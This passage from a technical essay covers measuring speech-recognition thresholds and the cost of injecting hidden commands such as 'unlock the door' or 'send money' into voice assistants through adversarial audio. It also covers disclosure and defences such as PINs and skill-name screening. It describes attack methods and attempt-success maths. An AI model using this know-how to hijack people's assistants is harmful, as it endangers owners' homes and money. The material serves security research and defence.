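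Steady noise with the frequency content of speech is a good starting point. For an Arabic hearing test, Zokoll, Buschermöhle and colleagues (2025), in *Applicability and Normative Data for an Arabic Matrix Sentence Test*, made such noise by laying the test's sentences over one another 30 times. Fluctuating noise is closer to the sound of a café or a street but gives less precise results. In simulations for *Thoughts on the potential to compensate a hearing loss in noise* (2021), recognition improved more gradually with SNR in fluctuating noise, and results were more scattered. A team could use steady noise for the main comparison and café noise to check whether the ranking of the commands changes.

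A hosted recogniser with fixed settings will usually return the same transcript each time it gets the same file, so each repeat needs a new stretch of noise or, better, a new speaker. In injection trials, every target phrase should go into the same carriers, all long enough for the longest phrase, and each pairing of phrase and carrier needs several perturbations from independent runs of the attack.

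### A matching rule fixed in advance

The team has to decide before the test whether success means the exact text or the intended action, because the choice can shift the threshold noticeably. *Development and evaluation of the Digit Triplet Test in Swahili language* reports two thresholds for the same listening test, −10.3 dB when each digit was scored separately and −8.9 dB when each group of three was scored as a unit. Similarly, requiring every word of a command to be right will tend to give long commands higher thresholds.

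Exact matching can also count a spelling difference as an error, as it did when Alexa transcribed "main" as "Maine". In the telephone data, "yup" and "yep" had the highest estimated error on both recognisers for this reason. If the team saves the raw transcripts, it can score them under both rules, but it should decide beforehand which score will be the main result. Otherwise it could choose whichever rule gives the more interesting ranking.

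Lepori and Firestone (2020), in *Can you hear me now?*, provide a model for these measurements. They ran five experiments on whether people understand garbled commands, and registered their hypotheses, sample sizes, exclusion rules and planned analyses in advance. As a control in one experiment, people compared each garbled clip with the same clip played backwards, which has the same length, loudness and frequencies. A team could also play its perturbations backwards. If the reversed version still made the recogniser output "send money", the particular sequence of sounds in the perturbation could not be the cause.

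### From success rates to a recognition threshold

For each command, the team plots the share of correct transcripts against SNR and fits an S-shaped curve called a logistic function:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(SNR − a)))

Here a is the recognition threshold, the SNR at which P is 50%, and b sets how steeply the curve rises. The table shows two invented commands with b = 0.5 and thresholds of 2 and 8 dB.

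| SNR | Command A (threshold 2 dB) | Command B (threshold 8 dB) |
|---|---|---|
| 15 dB | 99.8% | 97.1% |
| 8 dB | 95.3% | 50.0% |
| 5 dB | 81.8% | 18.2% |
| 2 dB | 50.0% | 4.7% |
| −5 dB | 2.9% | 0.2% |

The thresholds are always 6 dB apart, but the gap in success rates is under 3 percentage points at 15 dB and about 64 points at 5 dB. A test at 15 dB alone would understate the difference in sensitivity because of the ceiling effect.

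At the threshold, the curve rises by b/4 per decibel, or 12.5 percentage points in this example. That slope is realistic for people. Zokoll and colleagues found 13.3 points per decibel for Arabic sentences, and the Swahili digit test gave about 20. Recognisers could have steeper or flatter curves. Stanford Medicine's *Fitzgerald Compares Human and Machine Speech Recognition in Noise* describes modern recognisers as ranging from normal to mildly impaired in noise by human standards, so the SNRs used in hearing tests are a sensible starting point.

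Zokoll and colleagues first tested 500 recorded words at SNRs from −20 to +2.5 dB, in steps of 2.5 dB, and fitted a curve to each word. They later checked their finished test lists at only three SNRs, chosen to give about 20%, 50% and 80% correct. A product team could also test a wide range first and then concentrate its trials where the curve is steep. The hearing test in *Speech Recognition and Listening Effort in Cochlear Implant Recipients and Normal-Hearing Listeners* automates this by adjusting the SNR after each response. Within 30 trials, it converges on the 19% and 81% points, which together give the threshold and the slope. With b = 0.5, those points lie 2.9 dB on either side of the threshold.

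A threshold at 50% may seem too low for a product that has to work nearly every time, but it is the easiest point to measure. For n independent trials at an SNR where the success rate is p, the standard error of the estimated SNR is roughly

1 / (b × √(n × p(1 − p)))

if b is known. With b = 0.5 and 100 trials, this gives 0.4 dB at the 50% point, 0.5 dB at the 80% point and 0.9 dB at the 95% point. The team can measure the 50% point and use the fitted curve to estimate where the command reaches 95%.

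### When the simple curve does not fit

The formula assumes that a command's success rate approaches 100% as the noise disappears. If its clean accuracy is only 80%, the curve needs that ceiling:

P(correct) = c / (1 + exp(−b(SNR − a)))

where c is the clean accuracy. The value a is now the SNR at which the command reaches half its ceiling, 40% in this case. It reaches 50% at a − ln(2c − 1)/b, which is about 1 dB higher when b = 0.5. If c is 50% or less, as it was for many of the single words sent to Alexa, the command has no threshold, and the team should report its clean accuracy instead.

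A recogniser that must choose from a short list will sometimes guess right, so it needs a floor as well. With ten equally likely options, the success rate never falls much below 10%, however loud the noise is.

Some commands won't produce enough different scores to estimate a slope. *FreeHear*, a hearing test with spoken digits, had this problem with a few digits. It gave those digits the average slope of the others and estimated only the position of the curve. This works if the slopes are similar, which the team can check on the commands with better data.

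Hearing tests also aim for items of equal difficulty. Ceccato and colleagues adjusted the volume of each digit to bring its threshold closer to the average. *Optimization of the Speech Test Material* suggests that developers can justify dropping a digit whose curve is much flatter than the rest. A study of commands should do neither, because its purpose is to find differences between commands. A command with a flat curve should stay in the study because the flatness may mean that it works well for some speakers and badly for others.

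### Injection cost at a stated success rate

The team can also measure how large a perturbation each target phrase needs. It can express the size in decibels relative to the carrier, so that −30 dB means an SNR of 30 dB and a higher number means a louder perturbation. For each phrase, it records how the success rate changes with the limit on perturbation size, then finds the limit at which the phrase reaches a chosen success rate across the carriers, such as 50%.

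The success rate at a single limit can be misleading even when it is far from 0% and 100%. These two invented phrases have curves with different slopes:

| Perturbation limit | Phrase C | Phrase D |
|---|---|---|
| −40 dB | under 0.1% | 18.2% |
| −34 dB | 11.9% | 50.0% |
| −28 dB | 98.2% | 81.8% |
| −10 dB | 100% | 99.8% |

At −34 dB, phrase D looks much easier to inject. At −28 dB, phrase C does, and at −10 dB there is no visible difference. The level each phrase needs also depends on the target success rate. For 50% success, phrase C needs −32 dB and phrase D needs −34 dB, so D's level is 2 dB lower. For 90% success, C needs −29.8 dB and D needs −25.2 dB, so C's level is 4.6 dB lower.

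Real phrases could differ like this if one depends more on the carrier. Phrase D might need only a very small perturbation in carriers that already contain some of its sounds and a large one in all others. Reporting the perturbation size needed for both 50% and 90% success would reveal such a phrase. The size needed for 10% success is also worth reporting, because an attacker who can choose the carrier would care more about the carriers that need the smallest perturbations.

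Some attempts will fail even at the maximum loudness allowed. The team should record their required loudness as "above the limit" and keep them in the analysis, because dropping them would remove the hardest combinations of phrase and carrier and make a difficult phrase look easier. The median required loudness remains usable as long as attempts succeed on more than half of the carriers.

### Costs belong to an attack method

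Yakura and Sakuma's improved algorithm lowered the perturbation level needed to inject "open the door" by 8 dB, but not the level needed for "hello world". Each reported level therefore needs to be accompanied by the name and version of the attack method, its settings, the number of steps and the recogniser it had access to. Wording such as "this method injected 'send money' at −30 dB" claims only what the team observed, without suggesting that the level is a fixed property of the phrase.

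The team should give every phrase the same number of steps and restarts, and choose the settings on a separate set of commands. Tuning the attack by hand for a few familiar phrases would distort the comparison. The team should also check whether the attack was still improving when the search stopped. If it was still improving for long phrases but not for short ones, some of the apparent effect of length would come from the step limit.

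Running a second attack method would help explain the ranking. If both methods need larger perturbations for the same phrases, the phrases are the likely cause. If the rankings disagree, the differences mainly reflect the algorithms. Either way, each measured perturbation size is still an upper bound on the smallest one that would work.

### How many trials

To plan the number of trials, the team has to decide how small a difference it wants to detect. For two commands with true success rates p₁ and p₂, a standard formula for the number of trials per command is

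n = (1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)))² / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p̄ is the average of the two rates. The value 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and 0.84 gives 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. For 90% and 75%, n is about 100. For 90% and 85%, it is nearly 700.

Testing near the threshold takes fewer trials. If b = 0.5, two commands with success rates of 90% and 75% at the same SNR have thresholds 2.2 dB apart. At an SNR midway between those thresholds, they would succeed about 63% and 37% of the time, and about 55 trials each would be enough to tell them apart.

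These figures assume independent trials. Suppose the team has 20 speakers and tests each one's recording of a command with five stretches of noise, for 100 trials in all. If results from the same recording have a correlation of 0.5, the 100 trials are worth only

100 / (1 + (5 − 1) × 0.5) ≈ 33

independent ones. One trial from each of 100 speakers would be much better. For the 48 commands, that means 4,800 recordings. Tests at five SNRs would then need 24,000 transcriptions, which is little work for a recogniser the team hosts itself. Recruiting the speakers would be the expensive part. On the attack side, a shared perturbation counts as one sample however many carriers the team adds it to. Wilson intervals would be too narrow in both cases.

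With 48 commands, there are 1,128 pairs. Testing each pair at a 5% false-alarm rate would produce about 56 apparent differences even if all the commands were equally easy. The team should name the few comparisons it cares about in advance, or fit a single model to all the commands.

### One model for commands, speakers and carriers

A mixed-effects logistic model can analyse all the trials together. For ordinary speech, it might be

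ln(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + b × SNR + β₁ × length + β₂ × frequency + … + command + speaker + noise sample

where p is the probability of a correct transcript. The left side is the log-odds, which are 0 at 50%, about 2.2 at 90% and about −2.2 at 10%. The model for injection replaces SNR with the perturbation limit, and the speaker and noise sample with the carrier and the individual perturbation.

Length and frequency are fixed effects, so the model estimates one value for each. The last three terms are random effects. For example, the model treats the speakers in the study as a sample from a larger population and estimates how much that population varies. *Model-Based Approach for Measuring the Fairness in ASR* (2021) recommends treating the group as a fixed effect and the individual speaker as a random effect when comparing groups of speakers. The paper models error counts, so it uses a different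 type of regression, but the same reasoning applies to commands scored as right or wrong.

The command term captures the variation that the listed properties don't explain, which could be large. Goldwater and colleagues fitted a similar model with random effects for speaker and word. On both recognisers, removing the word term worsened the fit more than removing all their measures of length, pronunciation, homophones and neighbours. Even a good list of properties therefore can't replace testing the commands themselves. Repeating the comparison on a current recogniser would show whether this still holds.

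The standard deviation of the command term measures the spread between commands, and the team should report it next to the mean. Suppose a typical command succeeds 90% of the time and the standard deviation is 1 in log-odds. About one command in six would then succeed less than 77% of the time, and one in forty less than 55%. With b = 0.5, a standard deviation of 1 is equivalent to 2 dB of SNR. If the model includes length and frequency, the standard deviation covers only the variation they do not explain, so the team should also fit a model without them to get the total spread.

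The model can also include interactions. Alexa turned "fade" into "feed" far more often for speakers from one region, which a single score for "fade" would hide. Mojarad and Tang let the effect of adding a language model vary by word and by speaker. A product team could let the effect of region vary in the same way, or give each command its own slope. Each addition needs more data, so the team should start with the interactions it has reason to expect.

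Finally, the estimated command effects can be used to compare two recognisers, or two versions of one. Across 3,867 words, the word effects on the two telephone recognisers correlated at 0.69. Speaker effects correlated more strongly, at 0.92. Many words were therefore hard for both systems, but a ranking of words from one would have been only a rough guide to the other.

### Does the threshold predict the cost?

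The central test is the rank correlation, across commands, between recognition threshold and injection cost. It would help settle whether the commands a recogniser detects best are also the easiest to forge. Robust commands have low thresholds, so a positive correlation would mean that they tend to be easier to inject, and a negative one that they tend to be harder.

Kendall's tau suits this test because it uses only the order of the commands. *Non-intrusive speech intelligibility prediction using automatic speech recognition derived measures* (2020) used it to compare scores computed from a recogniser with human word recognition, two scales that have no simple conversion. Thresholds and costs are both in decibels, but they describe different things, and nobody knows whether the relation between them is a straight line. The calculation is

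tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite orders) / all pairs

If 700 of the 1,128 pairs of commands were in the same order and 428 in opposite orders, tau would be 0.24.

None of the attack experiments described so far measured both the threshold for a set of commands and how hard each one is to inject. Carlini and colleagues came closest, with success rates for three phrases across a range of SNRs, but their garbled audio began as speech containing the phrase. Three phrases would also be too few, because two unrelated rankings of three items agree perfectly one time in six.

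With 48 commands, the test has about an 80% chance of detecting a tau of 0.28 in either direction. With ten commands, the usual number in attack papers, tau would have to be about 0.6 or more for the same chance of detection. Extra trials on the same ten commands would not make up for the smaller number.

Measurement error pulls the correlation towards zero. If random error accounts for 20% of the variance in the thresholds and 50% of the variance in attack effort, a true linear correlation of 0.6 would appear as about 0.38. The team can estimate this error by splitting the speakers and carriers into halves and comparing the rankings from each half. If the two halves disagree, a correlation near zero is only weak evidence that thresholds and attack effort are unrelated.

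Even an accurate tau near zero could mean either that recognition threshold and attack difficulty are unrelated or that the opposite effects of length and word frequency cancel out. The team can use the grid of commands to check this by computing tau separately for short and long commands, and for common and rare wording. It should also repeat the test with difficulty measured using the second attack method. If tau changes sign between the two methods, the result depends on the attack, and the team cannot use recognition thresholds to predict which commands are at risk.

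### Results for harmful commands

A ranking of commands by how hard they are to inject can help attackers as well as defenders. The team can reduce the risk during the study by working only with audio files on an isolated copy of the recogniser, so that no attack audio has to be played through a loudspeaker, where it could reach someone else's device. The software that normally carries out commands should only log them, especially ones like "call 911" or "send money".

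Before publishing, the team should tell whoever can fix the problem. If the recogniser is built on another organisation's model, that organisation needs to know too, because other products may share the weakness. It will need the exact phrases, the software version and enough detail to repeat the measurement. The team should agree on a publication date and, after the fix, test again with newly made attack audio as well as the old recordings.

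The public account can still include the method, the spread between commands, and the correlation and its uncertainty. For harmful commands, the team could replace the wording with codes and give only the length, frequency and type of sound. Other researchers could then check most of the analysis without getting a list of the dangerous phrases that are easiest to target, or audio that produces them. They could not repeat the test on those phrases, so the team might share the wording privately with researchers who have a good reason to ask.

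Harmless phrases can replace harmful ones in the public data. For their listening experiments, Lepori and Firestone got the code for the garbling attack from Nicholas Carlini, one of its inventors. They applied it to phrases that don't tell a phone to do anything, such as "laughter is the best medicine", and published all their audio. A product team could release its full results for the harmless half of the grid, which matches the harmful half in length, sounds and word frequency.

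## Choosing and protecting commands

Once a product team knows which commands its recogniser confuses and which ones attackers can inject, it can reword some commands and require a check before carrying out others. Rewording prevents many ordinary mistakes but is a much weaker defence against attacks, because an attacker can choose whichever accepted wording is easiest to inject and play it as often as necessary.

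### A railway menu with two bad pairs

Pandey and Kopparapu (2016), in *Evaluating the Performance of a Speech Recognition based System*, looked for confusable words in a Hindi telephone service for railway passengers before its launch. At the first prompt, callers chose one of five services, such as fares, arrivals or booking status (PNR), by saying any of 14 Hindi and English words or phrases. For example, "kiraya" and "fare" both led to fares.

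The researchers compared the phonemes of every pair using edit distance, the lowest total weight of the insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one string into another. "Luck" becomes "lock" with one substitution. Turning "pnr" into "prasthan" (departure) takes three substitutions and one insertion. The reported distance is 5.2 instead of 4 because an edit can have a weight above 1. The paper does not list the weights, but "kiraya jankari" (fare information) adds seven phonemes to "kiraya", and the two are 8.4 apart, or 1.2 per added phoneme.

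| Pair | Distance | Confused in tests |
|---|---|---|
| "pnr" and "prasthan" | 5.2 | 19 of 20 |
| "sahi" (right) and "galat" (wrong) | 5.7 | never |
| "fare" and "pnr" | 5.8 | 17 of 20 |
| "kiraya" and "pnr" | 6.2 | not reported |

Because the recogniser never confused "sahi" and "galat", Pandey and Kopparapu used the distance between them, 5.7, as the threshold for a safe pair. One pair is too few to set a threshold, and the recogniser badly confused "fare" and "pnr" even though their distance was slightly above it. Ranking pairs by distance worked better, since the two pairs that failed were the closest of all 91, but the paper gives no test results for the other pairs on the menu, so some of those may have failed too. Both failed pairs contain "pnr", which had a different vowel in the recogniser's pronunciation dictionary on its own than in "pnr jankari", so a faulty dictionary entry may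 have caused some of the confusion.

The team removed "fare" and "pnr" from the menu and reports that accuracy at this prompt rose by "as much as 90%", but does not give the accuracy before or after. A rise of 90 percentage points would require a starting accuracy of 10% or less, so the figure probably measures something else.

Callers could still reach every service, because "kiraya" and "pnr jankari" remained. But someone who said "fare" might get an error or the wrong service, so the prompt has to tell callers which words to use. A team should also ignore close pairs that lead to the same action, such as "arrival" and its Hindi equivalent "aagaman", because the caller gets arrivals even if the recogniser confuses the two.

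Developers of a current product can apply the same method to the phrases it accepts, then test the closest pairs with real speakers. Choosing commands that sound less alike should also hinder attacks that turn one command into another, such as the one Guo and colleagues carried out with "turn right" and "turn left". It offers little protection when an attacker hides a command in a song, because the original audio contains neither command.

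### App names that sound alike

Designers of a voice-app store can't choose all the names themselves. To prevent skill squatting, Kumar and colleagues suggested that Amazon check new skill names for confusable sounds. Hooda, Wallace and colleagues (2022), in *SkillFence*, tested Amazon's review process with a skill called Phitbit, which they never released to users. On one attempt, the reviewers' request opened the real Fitbit skill, so they reported that Phitbit did not work. Phitbit passed on a later attempt, although Amazon's guidelines prohibited names that sound too similar.

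Stricter screening would also block honest developers. Hooda and colleagues counted 8,978 skills that shared their spoken name with at least one other. In *Hey Alexa, is this Skill Safe?*, Lentzsch, Shah and colleagues found 9,948 such skills in the US store alone, but they found no substantial malicious squatting. If every name had to be unique, someone could also register a well-known company's name before the company did.

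SkillFence, a browser extension, instead tries to work out which skill the user wants. If someone regularly visits Fitbit's website or has its Android app, the extension enables the Fitbit skill and disables skills with similar names. To avoid enabling an impostor skill, it looks for a link from the company's website to the skill's page on Amazon.

SkillFence also uses edit distance, but substituting one phoneme for another costs less if the two often replace each other in alternative pronunciations of English words:

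cost(α, β) = 1 − (times α and β replace each other) / (occurrences of α + occurrences of β)

If two phonemes each occur 1,000 times and replace each other 200 times in all, swapping one for the other counts as 0.9. The total is then adjusted for the name's length. The method needs only a pronunciation dictionary, so a store could check thousands of names with little effort. It could miss errors peculiar to one recogniser, such as Alexa transcribing "mill" as "no".

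In tests on similar names, Alexa opened the wrong skill in 30 of 106 trials with synthetic speech and 13 of 48 with human recordings. When the researchers enabled the intended skill and disabled the one with the closest name, Alexa made no errors in either test. They then simulated the SkillFence extension using the skills, apps and browsing histories of 116 Alexa owners. Correct openings rose from 194 to 251, and wrong ones fell from 23 to 6. SkillFence also disabled about 9% of the skills that people needed and failed to disable about 20% of the skills with confusable names.

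These results depended partly on manual work. The automatic search found website links for only 474 of 3,659 skills that connect to a user's account. The researchers report that they manually added 72 of the 162 skills in the user study. Setup also took about an hour per user because the extension could enable or disable only one skill at a time.

Hooda and colleagues did not design SkillFence to stop attack audio. If Alexa transcribes a song as "open Fitbit", the extension only helps ensure that the real Fitbit skill opens.

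### Checks that depend on the action

Success rates for the ten commands in Devil's Whisper differed about fivefold on Google Assistant. The possible harm varies far more, from an unwanted song to an unlocked front door. A team should therefore base its checks for each command on what the command does, and keep them even for phrases that seem hard to inject. How hard a phrase is to inject can also change within months, as it did for "play music" on Google Home.

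Google's *Secondary User Verification*, a set of rules for makers of smart-home devices, mostly follows this principle. As of April 2026, it required a PIN to unlock a door, open a garage or disarm an alarm, but only a yes-or-no confirmation to lock the door or arm the alarm. The PIN requirement depended on the device as well as the verb, since it applied to turning a camera on or off but not a light.

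Amazon keeps voice unlocking off until the owner enables it in the Alexa app, according to a developer page updated in September 2026. The lock maker Nuki says Alexa then always asks for a security code before unlocking. Owners also have to opt in to disarming an alarm by voice, which requires a spoken code each time, according to Amazon's October 2026 page.

Some assistants don't accept a spoken code for these actions. A specialist on the Google Nest Community forum wrote that Gemini, Google's newer assistant, blocks unlocking doors and opening garages. Eufy, another lock maker, says in its *Apple Home Feature Guide* that an iPhone has to be unlocked before Siri can unlock a door. These restrictions are safer but less convenient. In a 2025 post on Apple's forum, *How can I bypass HomeKit security restriction for hands-free garage entry*, a user complained about having to unlock a phone every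 time they asked Siri to open the garage, and wanted to use dummy switches to get around the rule. People may remove a check if it annoys them enough.

Protections for payments are more often optional. Alexa owners can set a four-digit code, as Amazon's *Require a Voice Code for Purchases with Alexa* explains, or turn off voice purchasing. They can also restrict orders to recognised voices, but that restriction doesn't cover digital purchases or Amazon Pay transactions, according to Amazon's *Manage an Alexa Voice ID for Purchases with Alexa*.

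Google's rules for smart-home devices do not cover phone calls, and it is unclear whether any major assistant requires a check before placing one. A PIN could dangerously delay an emergency call, so a reasonable compromise might be to let emergency calls through and require an unlocked phone for expensive or unfamiliar numbers.

The team should attach any check to the action, not to a particular phrase. The lock maker Schlage notes that owners can include unlocking in an Alexa routine, a series of actions they can trigger with a phrase they choose. If "good night" triggers a routine that unlocks a door, that phrase needs the same protection as "unlock the door".

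### Confirmations, PINs and voices

A yes-or-no confirmation catches many accidental errors, because the owner can hear what the assistant is about to do. It is weaker against an attacker, who can also play "yes", especially when nobody is in the room to hear the question. Google does not recommend this kind of confirmation for security devices.

A PIN protects an action because the attacker does not know the digits, even if they are easy to inject. Three different guesses at a randomly chosen four-digit PIN have a 0.03% chance of including the right one. Google lets device makers send the user to the device's app after too many wrong codes, which makes longer guessing impractical. Someone nearby can still overhear or record a spoken PIN, and Schlage recommends changing it regularly.

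Checking the speaker's voice is less reliable. Siri's check accepted more than a third of the synthetic voices in the 2017 *DolphinAttack* tests. An attacker could also hide a command in a recording of the owner, since the short commands that Dar and colleagues hid in people's speech rarely changed the speaker's apparent identity. Current voice checks may be better, but relying on one alone to approve a payment would be risky.

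### Rewording dangerous commands

A team might instead try to replace "unlock the door" with a phrase that is harder to inject, but the new phrase could also be harder to recognize when the owner says it. Nobody has yet tested whether recognition threshold and injection cost rise together across commands. If a new wording raised both by 6 dB, with the threshold going from 2 to 8 dB, the owner's success rate at an SNR of 8 dB would fall from 95% to 50% on a curve with b = 0.5.

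The attacker would need a perturbation with four times the power, but might avoid this by choosing a different carrier. In Yakura and Sakuma's experiment, changing the carrier music reduced the perturbation needed for "open the door" by 8.1 dB.

Longer phrases might offer a better trade-off if they are both easier to recognise in noise and harder to inject. But at the 0.1 dB per character that Carlini and Wagner measured on DeepSpeech, a gain of 6 dB would take 60 extra characters, which few people would want to add to a command for opening a door.

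The old wording also has to stop working. If a product accepts several phrases for the same action, the attacker needs only the easiest one:

cost(action) = the lowest injection cost among all phrases that trigger it

An assistant that understands "unlock the door", "open up" and "let me in" is therefore no harder to attack than the easiest of those phrases. Rewording is probably even less useful with an audio language model, which may accept thousands of phrasings the team never considered. Restricting the action to one awkward phrase would make a voice assistant much less convenient.

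### Repeated attempts

Even a phrase that usually fails may succeed if the attacker keeps trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For p = 40% and five attempts, this is 1 − 0.6⁵, or 92%.

| Success rate per attempt | After 5 attempts | After 20 attempts | Attempts needed for a 90% chance |
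|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 92% | over 99.9% | 5 |
| 10% | 41% | 88% | 22 |
| 1% | 5% | 18% | 230 |

If rewording a command cuts its success rate from 40% to 10%, an attacker can make up for the difference with 17 more attempts. Ning and colleagues' device already sends each command five times.

Attempts often aren't independent. Feeding the same file into a recogniser again usually gives the same result. Over the air, one recording may keep failing because the loudspeaker is poor or the phone is too far away. A 40% average could mean that the attack always works in 40% of rooms and never in the rest, in which case the chance of success after five attempts in one room is still 40%. Between this extreme and full independence, a standard model of correlated attempts, the beta-binomial, gives a 66% chance of at least one success in five when the correlation is 0.5. The attacker can reduce the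 correlation by changing the recording, the carrier or the position of the loudspeaker.

Correlation matters less when one recording reaches many devices. If an online video plays near 100,000 phones, and each has a 1% chance of carrying out the hidden command, then on average 1,000 phones will carry it out, whether or not the results are correlated.

Limiting attempts is also difficult. A product can count wrong PINs, but a failed injection usually produces only an ordinary wrong transcript or none at all. The product may have no sign of an attack until a command succeeds, so it needs the check at that point.

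### Where a difficulty ranking helps

A team can use its measurements to choose between wordings that suit its users equally well and to decide which commands to test most often. If an update lets an attack inject "unlock the door" with a perturbation 10 dB quieter than before, the team can investigate before releasing the update.

If a team needs a loud perturbation to inject a command, that is not a good reason to remove the command's PIN, because a better method or a more suitable song might need a much quieter one. Finding a quiet perturbation that works is more informative, because it shows that such an attack is possible. The team may still decide that a check on "play music" is not worth the trouble.
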